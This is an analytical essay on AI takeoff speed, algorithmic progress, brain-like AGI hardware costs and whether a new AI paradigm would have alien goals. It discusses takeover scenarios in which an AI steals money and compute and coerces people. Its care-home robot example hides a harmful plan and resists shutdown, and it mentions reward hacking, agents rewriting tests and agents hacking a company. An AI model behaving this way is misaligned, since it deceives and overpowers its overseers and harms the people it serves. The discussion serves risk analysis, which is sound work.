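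*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the transformer needed about a seventh of the computation to reach the same error, a gain equal to nearly two years of progress at the field's usual pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimated a 77-fold saving at 2017 computing budgets, or about four years of progress at the same pace. The public felt little effect until ChatGPT arrived five years after the transformer, because companies first had to learn that larger transformers kept improving and then pay for them.

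AlphaGo looks more like a sudden jump, but whether it was one depends on whose forecast one takes as the trend. The DeepMind program, which came before AlphaZero, beat the European Go champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier programs, had expected this to take another ten years. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted a superhuman program in about four years. AlphaGo was about a decade early by Coulom's forecast, but on time or a year late by Yamashita's.

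AlphaGo came from putting more effort into existing methods. A backgammon program had learned by playing against itself in 1992, and Go programmers had used the same kind of search for years. Most earlier Go programs were the work of one or two people, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and tested versions that ran on as many as 280 graphics processors. In October 2017, AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, which had seen no human games, beat an earlier version 100–0 after three days of training, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

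AlphaZero then applied the method to chess, and DeepMind reported that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. AlphaZero won their match with 64 per cent of the available points. *Truth from zero* (2017) calculates that this score implies a lead of only 100 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the available match points. The best chess programs had been gaining roughly 50 Elo points a year, so AlphaZero was perhaps two years ahead. That estimate may be too high, because Stockfish had to play without its usual opening library and with a fixed minute for each move.

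The same method therefore made a large difference in Go, where programs were weaker than people, and a small one in chess, where they were already superhuman. A new kind of AI would now have to compete with language models that can prove famous conjectures. In the fields where these models are strongest, even a very good new method might at first be only slightly better, as AlphaZero was in chess. Its lead would be larger where language models are still weak.

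Learning by self-play spread slowly beyond games because few other activities have rules that determine a winner. AlphaProof, the best-known success of AlphaZero's method in mathematics, appeared about seven years after AlphaZero. Greenblatt's Go calculation measures how fast one program improved during training, which is weak evidence of how soon a method becomes useful elsewhere.

### How the gains from better algorithms depend on scale

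The transformer was one of many improvements. Ho and colleagues estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold, or by half every eight months. That looks like a long series of small advances. To identify them, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer method of encoding word positions. Most improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

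Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared networks at different sizes. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−α) for an LSTM and as C^(−β) for a transformer, where C is the computation and β is larger than α. The transformer then matches an LSTM trained with C while using only C/f(C), where

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

The transformer's saving in computation relative to an LSTM grows with the computing budget. The researchers estimate that this saving grew by 63 per cent a year while budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the saving scales with the budget to the power of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles it. For 2023 budgets, they estimate savings of 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else, which multiply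 to about 3,400-fold. The 2023 figures are large extrapolations, since none of the models they trained had more than 30 million parameters.

If this is right, most of what looked like steady invention was a single change of method whose benefits grew each year as companies bought more chips. A future method like this would be hard to recognise, because in a small experiment it might look only slightly better than existing methods, or even worse. That fits Byrnes's expectation that the right method will seem irrelevant at first, but not his expectation that it will need very little hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model whose final training run used about a tenth as many chip-hours as a comparable American one, also work best at large scale.

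Byrnes uses the same research to support a sudden takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. His check is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, or about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down as

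6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering for specific chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He concludes that researchers fairly quickly get close to the best a given method can do. He uses this to argue, in reply to Greenblatt, that a brain-like system would not go through comparable years of gradual improvement.

The breakdown is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. After comments on his first version, he raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×. Other measures give far higher rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, finds that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter replied that this result depends on a few models that used unusually large amounts of computation for their ability.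 The essay also counts improvements in later training, which Byrnes lists separately.

Byrnes is right to leave out better data when he forecasts a system that would not depend on it. But the transformer, the best recent example of a new paradigm in his sense, delivered most of its gains only as budgets grew. His conclusion therefore also depends on the next method running well on little hardware, and the history of language models does not support that assumption.

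### Whether a trend can always be drawn afterwards

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that AI progress would be smooth. Because many people are trying to profit from AI, he expected that any system with an enormous effect would usually come after a slightly worse one with nearly as much effect. He also expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in 2021, and the two then debated it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

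Yudkowsky granted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that they have a proportionate effect. An hour before the Chicago reactor first sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced almost no power. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95 per cent as capable as the complete one. He said AlphaGo contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go. He predicted that after any fast takeoff, people would find earlier systems that pointed towards it and call it continuous.

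He has a point about hindsight, because anyone free to choose the measure and the dates can make many jumps disappear. For example, the transformer's 77-fold saving in 2017 was worth about four years of progress at the pace measured by Ho and colleagues, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. But much of that pace was due to the transformer. The smaller improvements, 2.6-fold over the six years to 2023, amount to 17 per cent a year. At that rate, the transformer's saving was worth about 27 years of progress, which AI Impacts would count as a clear discontinuity.

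A trend is stronger evidence if someone extrapolated it before the result was known, as Yamashita did for Go. The AI Impacts data also fit a careful version of Christiano's view, in which jumps are rare where many people are already working hard to improve what is being measured. Chess ratings, which programmers had competed over for decades, never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. Go had attracted much less money before DeepMind started working on it.

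A weakness of Yudkowsky's position is that years of smooth growth cannot count against it, because he expected the world economy to keep growing at its normal rate until the takeoff. The transatlantic records suggest that he and Christiano could both be right about different measures. A new kind of AI might improve steadily on every test its builders run but have almost no effect on the world until it can finish a whole job without help.

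### What a base rate can say about an unknown method

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that a large jump is unlikely by default, and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

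Trends in the AI Impacts study had a large, robust jump about once every thousand years on average, or about a 1 per cent chance per decade for a given trend. This rate covers all years, including the many in which nobody introduced a new method. In the terms used earlier, it is therefore closer to P(R), the overall chance of a jump, than to P(R | S), the chance of a jump given that a shift happens.

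The three AI cases are more relevant, and none produced a jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. But they are weak evidence, because even if half of all such shifts produced a jump that large, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three cases. All three are also methods that succeeded and became famous, so we can't learn much from them about how often promising methods fail.

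A century of progress is also too high a threshold for a field that moves this fast. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a jump of four years' progress, about the size of AlexNet's, would equal a 50,000-fold increase. AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity, but it could put one company far ahead of its rivals. The study's reassuring result about large jumps therefore doesn't rule out smaller ones that matter for a takeover.

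We can't use base rates to predict how much hardware an undiscovered method will need, or whether it will have to pass a threshold before it is useful. History is more informative about delays. Deep learning was held back until there was more data and faster chips, the transformer until budgets grew, and progress in Go until a large team worked on it. A new method would arrive when huge data centres are already built and investors are already looking for it. The companies that now lead adopted reasoning models, the most recent change of method, within months. A new method that worked would probably spread quickly, more like deep learning in the year after AlexNet than in the two decades before.

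## Who would control a new kind of AI

If a new method spreads within months, as deep learning did after AlexNet, several companies could remain about equally capable, as they are today. But if the method improves quickly enough, the first group to use it could already be far ahead by then. Who ends up in control depends on how fast the method spreads and how fast it improves, and both depend partly on how much hardware it needs.

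### How much hardware a brain-like system would need

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a brain-like system at human level and speed, and could even train it from scratch. He explained his reasoning in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) and gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then a top graphics card, could run such a system. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that a small company can easily rent.

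The calculation starts from the brain. Nerve cells send each other brief pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at connections called synapses. Byrnes assumes that computing the effect of one spike at one synapse takes about one arithmetic operation, which gives

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 operation = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second

An RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes thinks the true requirement is even lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program can use the brain's method without imitating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

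He adapted these figures from Joseph Carlsmith's wider study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith allowed for up to ten times as many synapses and up to 100 operations per spike, so his main range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. He also warned that these figures are for running a system, and that creating and training one is a separate and possibly much harder problem.

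For training, Byrnes again looks to people. A newborn takes about 20 years, or 630 million seconds, to become a competent engineer. In 2025 a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which then cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, and with H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 20 years of brain activity would cost the following:

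| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 20 years | Cost | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (Byrnes, with the hundredfold reduction) | 6 × 10²⁰ | $400 | 18 hours |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 6 × 10²² | $40,000 | 10 weeks |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | 6 × 10²³ | $400,000 | 2 years |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 6 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 200 years |

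Ten chips are enough only if the lower figures are right. But at 10¹⁵, a start-up could still rent the necessary 500 chips for two weeks, and the computation in the last row is only about three times what went into GPT-4. So within Carlsmith's main range, cost might keep out hobbyists, but it wouldn't keep out well-funded companies.

Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs a byte, the system takes up 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes thinks most of that capacity stores nothing useful. He first estimated that an adult's knowledge would fit into 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes is too much for one gaming card, but two H100s can hold it. Cannell expects training to need about 1,000 graphics processors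 because of memory. According to a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a gaming card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables of mostly nonzero numbers, whereas few of the brain's neurons are active at any moment.

These objections suggest that a single card is an optimistic estimate, but they don't make the technology unaffordable. At the rental price Byrnes quoted in 2023, 1,000 data-centre chips cost about $200,000 a week.

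The most important assumption is that the new system would learn as much from 20 years of experience as a person does. A person's education takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of work afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that the ratio for AI is several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. If the new method had a similar ratio, only the largest companies could train it, if anyone could.

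Byrnes's 75 per cent applies about three years after the method becomes widely known, when many people have had time to make it efficient. But the first working version could need far more hardware, as Greenblatt expects.

### Why cheap training pulls both ways

Byrnes infers that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Laws that identify developers by the size of their training runs would miss most of them. But he expects the first superintelligence to come from a small group that hardly anyone is watching.

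The two predictions are compatible because they concern different times. A company that trains language models has to show its progress because it needs customers and investors to pay for the next data centre. A group that needs only ten chips can keep quiet until it has finished. Byrnes doubts that it would release anything before then, because its engineers could spend the time improving the system instead. Once the method is public, everyone else can copy it at the same low cost, but by then the first group may be too far ahead for the copies to matter.

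Byrnes thinks a university group or a start-up could well be first, because people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. If such a group found something promising, it might improve it on the machines it already has. Greenblatt gives a 3 per cent chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He would raise that slightly out of respect for people who think it more likely. His estimate excludes a team that took a year or had a few thousand chips. A secretive group could also be well funded, since SSI and AMI Labs each raised a billion dollars or more before having a product.

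A hybrid would not necessarily favour the companies that own the best language models, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and add a new learning method to it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A small group with the right idea could therefore start from a fairly recent language model at almost no cost.

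### When a lead is long enough

A simple rule shows how speed and secrecy combine. Let L be the leader's head start, and let T be the time from the point where the new method first becomes useful to the point where its owner has a decisive strategic advantage. One actor wins if

L > T

The leader then finishes before its nearest rival reaches the useful stage. If its developers can't steer the AI, the AI itself may end up in control.

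In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the leader in a new paradigm had the same head start and needed two months to get from a useful system to a decisive advantage, it would have that advantage two months before its rival had a useful system. If it needed two years, the upper end of Byrnes's range for reaching superintelligence, it would be only a sixth of the way there when the rival started.

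Even in the slow case the leader stays somewhat ahead. Suppose capability has to grow by a factor F between first usefulness and decisive advantage, and grows at a steady exponential rate. When the leader finishes, a rival that started L months later is behind by a factor of

F^(L/T)

If AI capability grows by a factor of 1,000 during a two-year takeoff, a four-month lead leaves the leader about three times as capable as the rival. That is a large commercial advantage, but probably not enough to overpower everyone else. In a two-month takeoff, the same lead leaves the leader 1,000 times as capable, because its takeoff ends before the rival's begins.

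Growth may be uneven during a takeoff. If a two-year takeoff is slow for 22 months and nearly all the growth comes in the last two, a four-month lead is as useful as it would be in a two-month takeoff. The value of a lead depends on how long the fast period lasts, and rivals may not see that period coming.

The language-model industry gives some idea of how long leads last. GPT-4 topped Epoch's capability index for about a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the next-longest lead, just over three months, belonged to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

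The figure for o1 is the most relevant because that model introduced a new way of training. Competitors still caught up in a little over three months. By the rule, a lead of that length would be enough to win a two-month takeoff but not a six-month one. But the index counts only public releases, and a company that kept its system private could have a much longer lead without outsiders knowing.

A leader can also use part of its head start for safety. If L is four months and T is two, it has two months to stop and test the system before a rival reaches the useful stage. Byrnes thinks such a deliberate slowdown is possible only if one group is far ahead and keeps its algorithm secret, and that the group would gain months at best. If T is instead two years, the leader has no such margin, but it has more time to notice problems along the way.

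### How fast the method would leak

L can change, because rivals can find the method themselves or get it from the leader, and a simple method is easy to pass on. Much of the method may be public from the start. Byrnes thinks progress towards brain-like AGI comes mainly from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code. He sees no realistic way to regulate this, and notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts struck the rule down. If he is right, rivals will already have read most of what the leader knows, and only the last few steps, which might fit in a short paper, will be secret.

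A company can withhold a paper more easily than it can stop staff from leaving with what they know. Someone who leaves a language-model company takes useful knowledge but not the data centre, the training data or a few hundred colleagues. If the new method needs none of these, one departing researcher could pass on nearly everything needed to reproduce it. Small groups should find it easier to keep a method secret, because a company of 50 has fewer people who could leave than a company of 5,000, though one of SSI's three founders left for Meta within about a year.

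Stealing a system that learns continually might be worth more than stealing a language model's weights, because a working copy would have to include the program that does the learning. A thief with only a language model's weights still has to learn how to make the next model. The theft might also be easier, since the whole system would fit on a memory stick if Byrnes's figure of 100 gigabytes is right. He expects trained weights to reach the black market eventually, so even if only a few companies could afford to train the system, many more people would end up with a copy.

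Copying through a public interface would work less well. As Patel noted in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, querying a rival's model yields data but not training tricks or the design of the network. A new learning method would also be hidden. A company that copied the answers of a system that had taught itself chemistry would get a model that knew some chemistry but could not teach itself biology. If the developers released nothing, rivals could not query the system at all.

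The four-month gap between open and closed models may therefore be a poor estimate of L after a shift. It would overstate the lead if one engineer could take the method to a competitor, and understate it if a loyal team kept the method secret. L is roughly the time until the method leaks plus the time rivals need to make it work. If the method takes three months to leak and one month to rebuild, the lead is again four months. If it leaks on the day it first works, the lead is one month, and a rival would be halfway through even a two-month takeoff when the leader finishes.

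### Companies with large data centres

A small group's head start may not last long once a large company has the method too. Alexander noted in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the leading AI companies already have the computing power to scale it up quickly. The number of leading actors would then stay about the same, or fall if the company with the most chips pulled ahead.

Suppose one chip runs one human-level worker. A group with ten chips and a four-month lead has done 40 worker-months of research. A company that has just copied the method and runs it on 100,000 chips does the same amount in about 17 minutes. The company would take longer than that to catch up, because much research has to be done in order, but it could test thousands of improvements at once while the small group tested ten.

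The small group could respond by getting more hardware, for example by renting chips or selling its services. An AI with bad intentions could also steal money and computing power. Byrnes thinks such advantages compound, since an AI that takes over some chips becomes better at taking over more. The small group therefore needs to get this hardware before a large company learns the method. Its chances go from good to poor as T increases from a few weeks to a year. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be very inefficient, the large companies will probably be first anyway, because nobody else could run them.

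Byrnes doubts the common hope that the big companies' systems, which would stay more capable because they have more hardware, would keep everyone else's in check. A much weaker system might still be able to design and release a deadly virus, and its success would depend more on its own ability than on how it compares with the best system. The owners of the strongest systems might also not use them for defence. Byrnes compares this to governments' failure to ban gain-of-function research, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although governments are far more powerful than the laboratories involved.

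### Free energy

How long T lasts depends on how much power there is to take. Byrnes calls this "free energy", a term he traces to Yudkowsky through Christiano. It means unused opportunities to gain money or influence, such as a profitable business that no one has started, a data centre with weak security, or people whom a skilled manipulator could win over. The same world can hold very little free energy for a person and a great deal for a superintelligence, since a flaw in a bank's software is useless to a thief who can't find it.

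Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up these opportunities first, leaving few for a hostile latecomer to exploit. Byrnes doesn't expect this to work. Even if takeoff is slower than he expects, and mediocre AI systems spread around the world for five years before a superintelligence arrives, he thinks they will take only the opportunities they can recognise. The superintelligence will find others, and could outbid or crush them all. He says adding a middle stage of AI geniuses, or even five stages, would not help, because at least one step would still open up enough new opportunities for whoever reached it first to overpower everyone else.

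Whether this is true depends on how many steps there are. Suppose a superintelligence is, by some measure, a million times as capable as a mediocre system. If capability rises in n equal steps, each multiplies it by

1,000,000^(1/n)

With two steps the factor is 1,000, and with five it is about 16. With 20 it is only 2, so a leader one step ahead would be twice as capable as its rivals. If the steps were unequal, the largest would be bigger than this. Byrnes's argument is therefore strong for a handful of steps but weak for dozens. He replies that such a gradual takeoff is implausible. In a two-year takeoff, 20 steps would last about five weeks each. Companies might release a new system every five weeks, but banks, hospitals and power companies could not rebuild their defences that often.

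Byrnes also considers requiring developers to publish everything, so that no one could get ahead. He thinks this would speed up the takeoff, that no government could enforce it against a small group with a few chips, and that whoever moved first would still gain a growing advantage. Another proposal is for a friendly AI to secure every data centre on Earth and then delete itself. But an AI able to do that would already have a decisive strategic advantage, even if it later gave that advantage up. Byrnes therefore sees no way to avoid a moment when one system could take control.

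### A better-defended world

One reply is that the new AI would arrive in a world already full of capable language models. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that constant hacking and manipulation by moderately competent models would be a mess, but would also leave less for the new AI to exploit, especially if people built better defences in response. The commenter still thought a lot would probably remain.

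Software security gives some evidence for both halves of that view. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own, and the company's partners were already using it to repair their products. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have updated, no attacker can exploit that flaw, however intelligent.

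But customers are often slow to update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers also get new models soon after defenders do. The UK's AI safety institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). So a defence that depends on having the better model has to work within about half a year.

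Language models also add to what an attacker could seize. A hostile AI could run more copies of itself in every new data centre, and an intruder could take over the software agents that companies allow to move money or write code. Better defences would probably lengthen T by closing the easy routes first, but they offer less protection against a system that finds kinds of attack no language model has found.

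The physical world may slow a superintelligence down more than software does. Another commenter argued that chips depend on power stations and supply chains that people maintain, and that developing technology to replace these would take at least a year of real-world experiments. Byrnes replied that an AI could earn or steal money and then hire, bribe, threaten or trick people into doing what it needs. He thinks that even if every person died, a human-level AI with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could salvage parts and slowly build more. The commenter accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, but only slowly and with difficulty.

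If a superintelligence needed a year to build its own industry after a two-month takeoff, T would be 14 months, and a four-month lead would not be enough. But a leader could win without factories by stopping its rivals, for instance by breaking into the data centres where they train their systems, and that could take days or weeks. The security of those data centres may therefore matter more than how fast robots can build factories.

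## Whether the goals of a new kind of AI would be alien

If one system gained a decisive strategic advantage, everyone's future would depend on its goals. Researchers stopped expecting alien goals mainly because language models learn their behaviour from human writing. A successor that learned differently would need another source of goals, which differs between the proposed designs.

| Design | What decides how the system acts | How concern for people could get in |
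|---|---|---|
| Language model | Habits copied from text, adjusted by later training | It comes with the text |
| LeCun's planner | A cost function, part of which the builders fix | The builders write it into the cost |
| Silver and Sutton's agents | Rewards from measured results | Users' feedback changes which results count |
| Brain-like AGI | Built-in drives, like hunger or curiosity in people | Somebody writes a drive for it |

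Training on text can give a model something like a goal even if nobody specifies one. A model that has only learned to predict text might continue the words "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. Once it controls a thermostat, the same habit can lead it to turn up the heating. Later training mostly selects among such habits. Most of what shaped the resulting models came from humans, though researchers disagree about whether these models already have alien goals.

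In the other designs, the goal starts as code or a measurement. Byrnes discusses this difference in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), the companion to his essay on speed. He imagines a blank space labeled "reward function" in a future AI's source code, and says nobody knows what to write there that would keep the AI from trying to kill everyone.

### Imitators and planners

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that random actions almost never build a company or found a science, so an AI that does either must have some way of finding the right actions. He argues that only two ways work in practice. The AI can imitate what a skilled person would do in the same situation, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals. He thinks imitation accounts for nearly everything language models can do, while a brain-like AGI would rely entirely on search.

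A model that imitates human text learns many things its developers don't have to specify. For example, people who help a stranger are rarely preparing to rob him, so a text in which someone acts kindly usually continues that way. A model that copies the kind behavior at the start tends to copy the rest too, and its developers never have to define kindness.

A planner gets nothing like this from watching people. In Byrnes's example, someone watching Ahmed stand in a queue can learn that he wants ice cream, that the queue leads to it and that nobody minds him being there. The observer still won't want to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Most people do feel some urge to copy others, but Byrnes attributes it to innate social drives, and it depends on whom they are watching. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they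 despise does. A brain-like AGI without such drives could learn everything about people and still treat them as part of its surroundings.

Byrnes's evidence comes from reinforcement learning before language models. In 2020 DeepMind published a collection of cases in which programs earned their reward in ways their builders had not intended. One program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. These programs were too weak to harm anyone and could not anticipate that people might object. The cases show that reward-driven systems exploit gaps in their reward, but not how far a system that understood people would exploit them.

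Byrnes nevertheless thinks that if a future brain-like AGI seems nice, and nobody has invented a new technique to make it so, people can be almost certain that it is pretending. This conclusion goes further than his argument supports. A planner without social drives has no reason to be kind for its own sake, but whether it has a reason to scheme depends on what it wants and how far ahead it plans. A warehouse robot whose goals never reach beyond the next ten minutes has little to gain from scheming. Byrnes himself does not object to ruthless planners that play chess or design chips. He worries about AI that could run a company for years, because that work needs goals that reach far into the future.

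### A reward and the plan that satisfies it

In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggested that a robot's fixed costs could include social drives. The robot might enjoy people's company and praise, take pleasure in their joy and find their pain unpleasant. LeCun did not explain how to compute these drives. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes guessed at a version an engineer might build.

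People watch video from the robot's cameras and answer five questions about each frame on a scale up to 10. Is the robot interacting with people? Do people nearby feel joy? Is it in their company? Is someone praising it? Is anyone in pain? A neural network learns to give the same ratings, and the engineers then freeze it inside the cost module. With equal weights, the robot tries to maximise

score = contact + joy + company + praise − pain

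Suppose the robot works in a care home, and a good afternoon rates 6 for contact, 6 for joy, 8 for company, 3 for praise and 2 for pain. Subtracting pain from the rest gives a total of 21. In Byrnes's alternative, the robot straps people into beds and gives them a constant drip of morphine and heroin, so that they lie in a daze and keep thanking it. That rates 10 each for contact, joy, company and praise and 0 for pain, for a total of 40, the highest possible score.

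A planner that compares imagined futures by this score prefers the drip. The score also gives it a reason to hide the plan. Suppose that if the robot announced its intentions, people would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, and life in the home would then go on as before. The expected score of the open plan is

0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 40 = 22.9

A plan that the robot keeps secret until nobody can interfere scores close to 40, so the search arrives at Bostrom's treacherous turn even though nobody made the robot dislike people or enjoy lying.

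The engineers could add penalties for restraints and for drugs, but the planner would then search for the best-scoring plan they had not thought of. Byrnes also imagines a robot whose score rises when it watches films of happy people. It starts to edit its own films and discovers that certain odd textures push the network's ratings far above those of any real scene. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and here the robot itself searches for them. This could become dangerous if somebody tried to switch off the film, because the robot would have a reason to stop them.

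A commenter objected that the cost module in LeCun's design reads the world model's summary of a scene, not the raw video. This might rule out some of the texture tricks, but not the drip, because the patients really are smiling and saying thank you.

Simpler drives can also cause trouble. A robot that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. A curious robot has a reason to resist people who would keep it on dull work. Designers may not be able to leave curiosity out, because the robot might not learn without it.

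Byrnes allows that the robot might refuse the drip, just as a person who knows that heroin feels wonderful can still decide against it. Both decisions would depend on a learned sense of what is good, and not directly on the reward signal. But the robot's learned sense could have errors of its own, especially about plans unlike anything the robot has tried. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a system that keeps learning, the reward corrects most such mistakes soon after the system acts. That is too late if the system has already edited its own reward function or copied itself to another computer.

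### How much training it takes to change a language model

Developers already train language models with both imitation and reward, so the human influence could fade without any change of paradigm. In July 2026 Byrnes compared how much the two kinds of training teach. Text prediction corrects a model at every token, while a practice attempt at a programming task gives it only a pass or a fail. If it succeeds with probability p, this result carries on average

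H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is never more than 1 bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If a text of 10,000 tokens teaches the model even a tenth of a bit per token, it provides 1,000 bits, compared with at most 1 from a practice attempt of the same length. By Byrnes's rough estimate, reinforcement learning that took up half of a model's training computation might supply 0.01 per cent of the information.

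*Foom & Doom 2* gives a made-up example of a model trying to find a difficult proof. With random weights, its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text raises that to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI ratings to 1 per cent, and practice on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, so the three stages contribute about 156, 3 and 5 bits. Text prediction supplies 95 per cent of the total, slightly less than the 99 per cent Byrnes attributes to imitation.

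Commenters replied that some bits matter far more than others. One said that most of what a model learns from text, such as which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, has no bearing on its goals, whereas a short description might be enough to specify a goal. In the care-home score, changing one bit could turn the minus sign in front of pain into a plus. Reinforcement learning could therefore leave a model's knowledge almost untouched and still change how the model uses it. The commenter thought the result might be a ruthless planner with some leftover human habits, or a very eager human-like character with a few ruthless instincts.

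Byrnes accepted most of this. He thinks models learn mostly sincere niceness from text, along with a little niceness that would turn treacherous given the chance and a good deal of incoherent behaviour. In his view, training on ratings removes much of the incoherence but cannot separate the two kinds of niceness, because they look the same to the rater. Training on checkable tasks makes lying and cheating more common, because it rewards success by any means. He considers it a bad sign that this training has already had that effect despite supplying so little information.

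He also says he cannot work out from first principles how fast the niceness disappears. Another commenter, who uses coding agents for research, offered some evidence that it is not disappearing very fast. An agent that has to make its program pass a test could rewrite the test instead. In the commenter's experience, agents occasionally do that, but they usually understand what the user wants and fix the program.

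### What the designers answer

LeCun argues that builders can put safety into the cost function. Slides by LeCun (2023) distinguish the objective for a particular task from fixed "guardrail" objectives, which apply to every task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* likewise includes violations of hard-coded constraints among the fixed costs. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says such systems would be safe "by design", whereas developers have to make language models safe by fine-tuning. His company, AMI Labs, also describes its future systems as "controllable and safe" in *Real World. Real Intelligence*.

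Planners have an advantage over language models for some kinds of safety. A planner can check each imagined result against a rule before it acts, while a language model has only a learned tendency to refuse. A guardrail that slows a robot arm whenever a person is within reach should work well, because sensors can measure speed and distance. But no sensor measures manipulation, so engineers would probably have to train a network to recognise it from examples, and the planner would then search for plans that the network wrongly accepts. LeCun's own paper leaves the problem open. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might deal with Byrnes's objections.

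LeCun does not think this makes the technology dangerous. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, the title's phrase "zero concerns" refers to a recent series of incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed poor oversight and badly designed test environments. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that companies could have prevented the incidents.

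*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports further reasons that Yann LeCun gave in Seoul on 12 October. He said present AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He said developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

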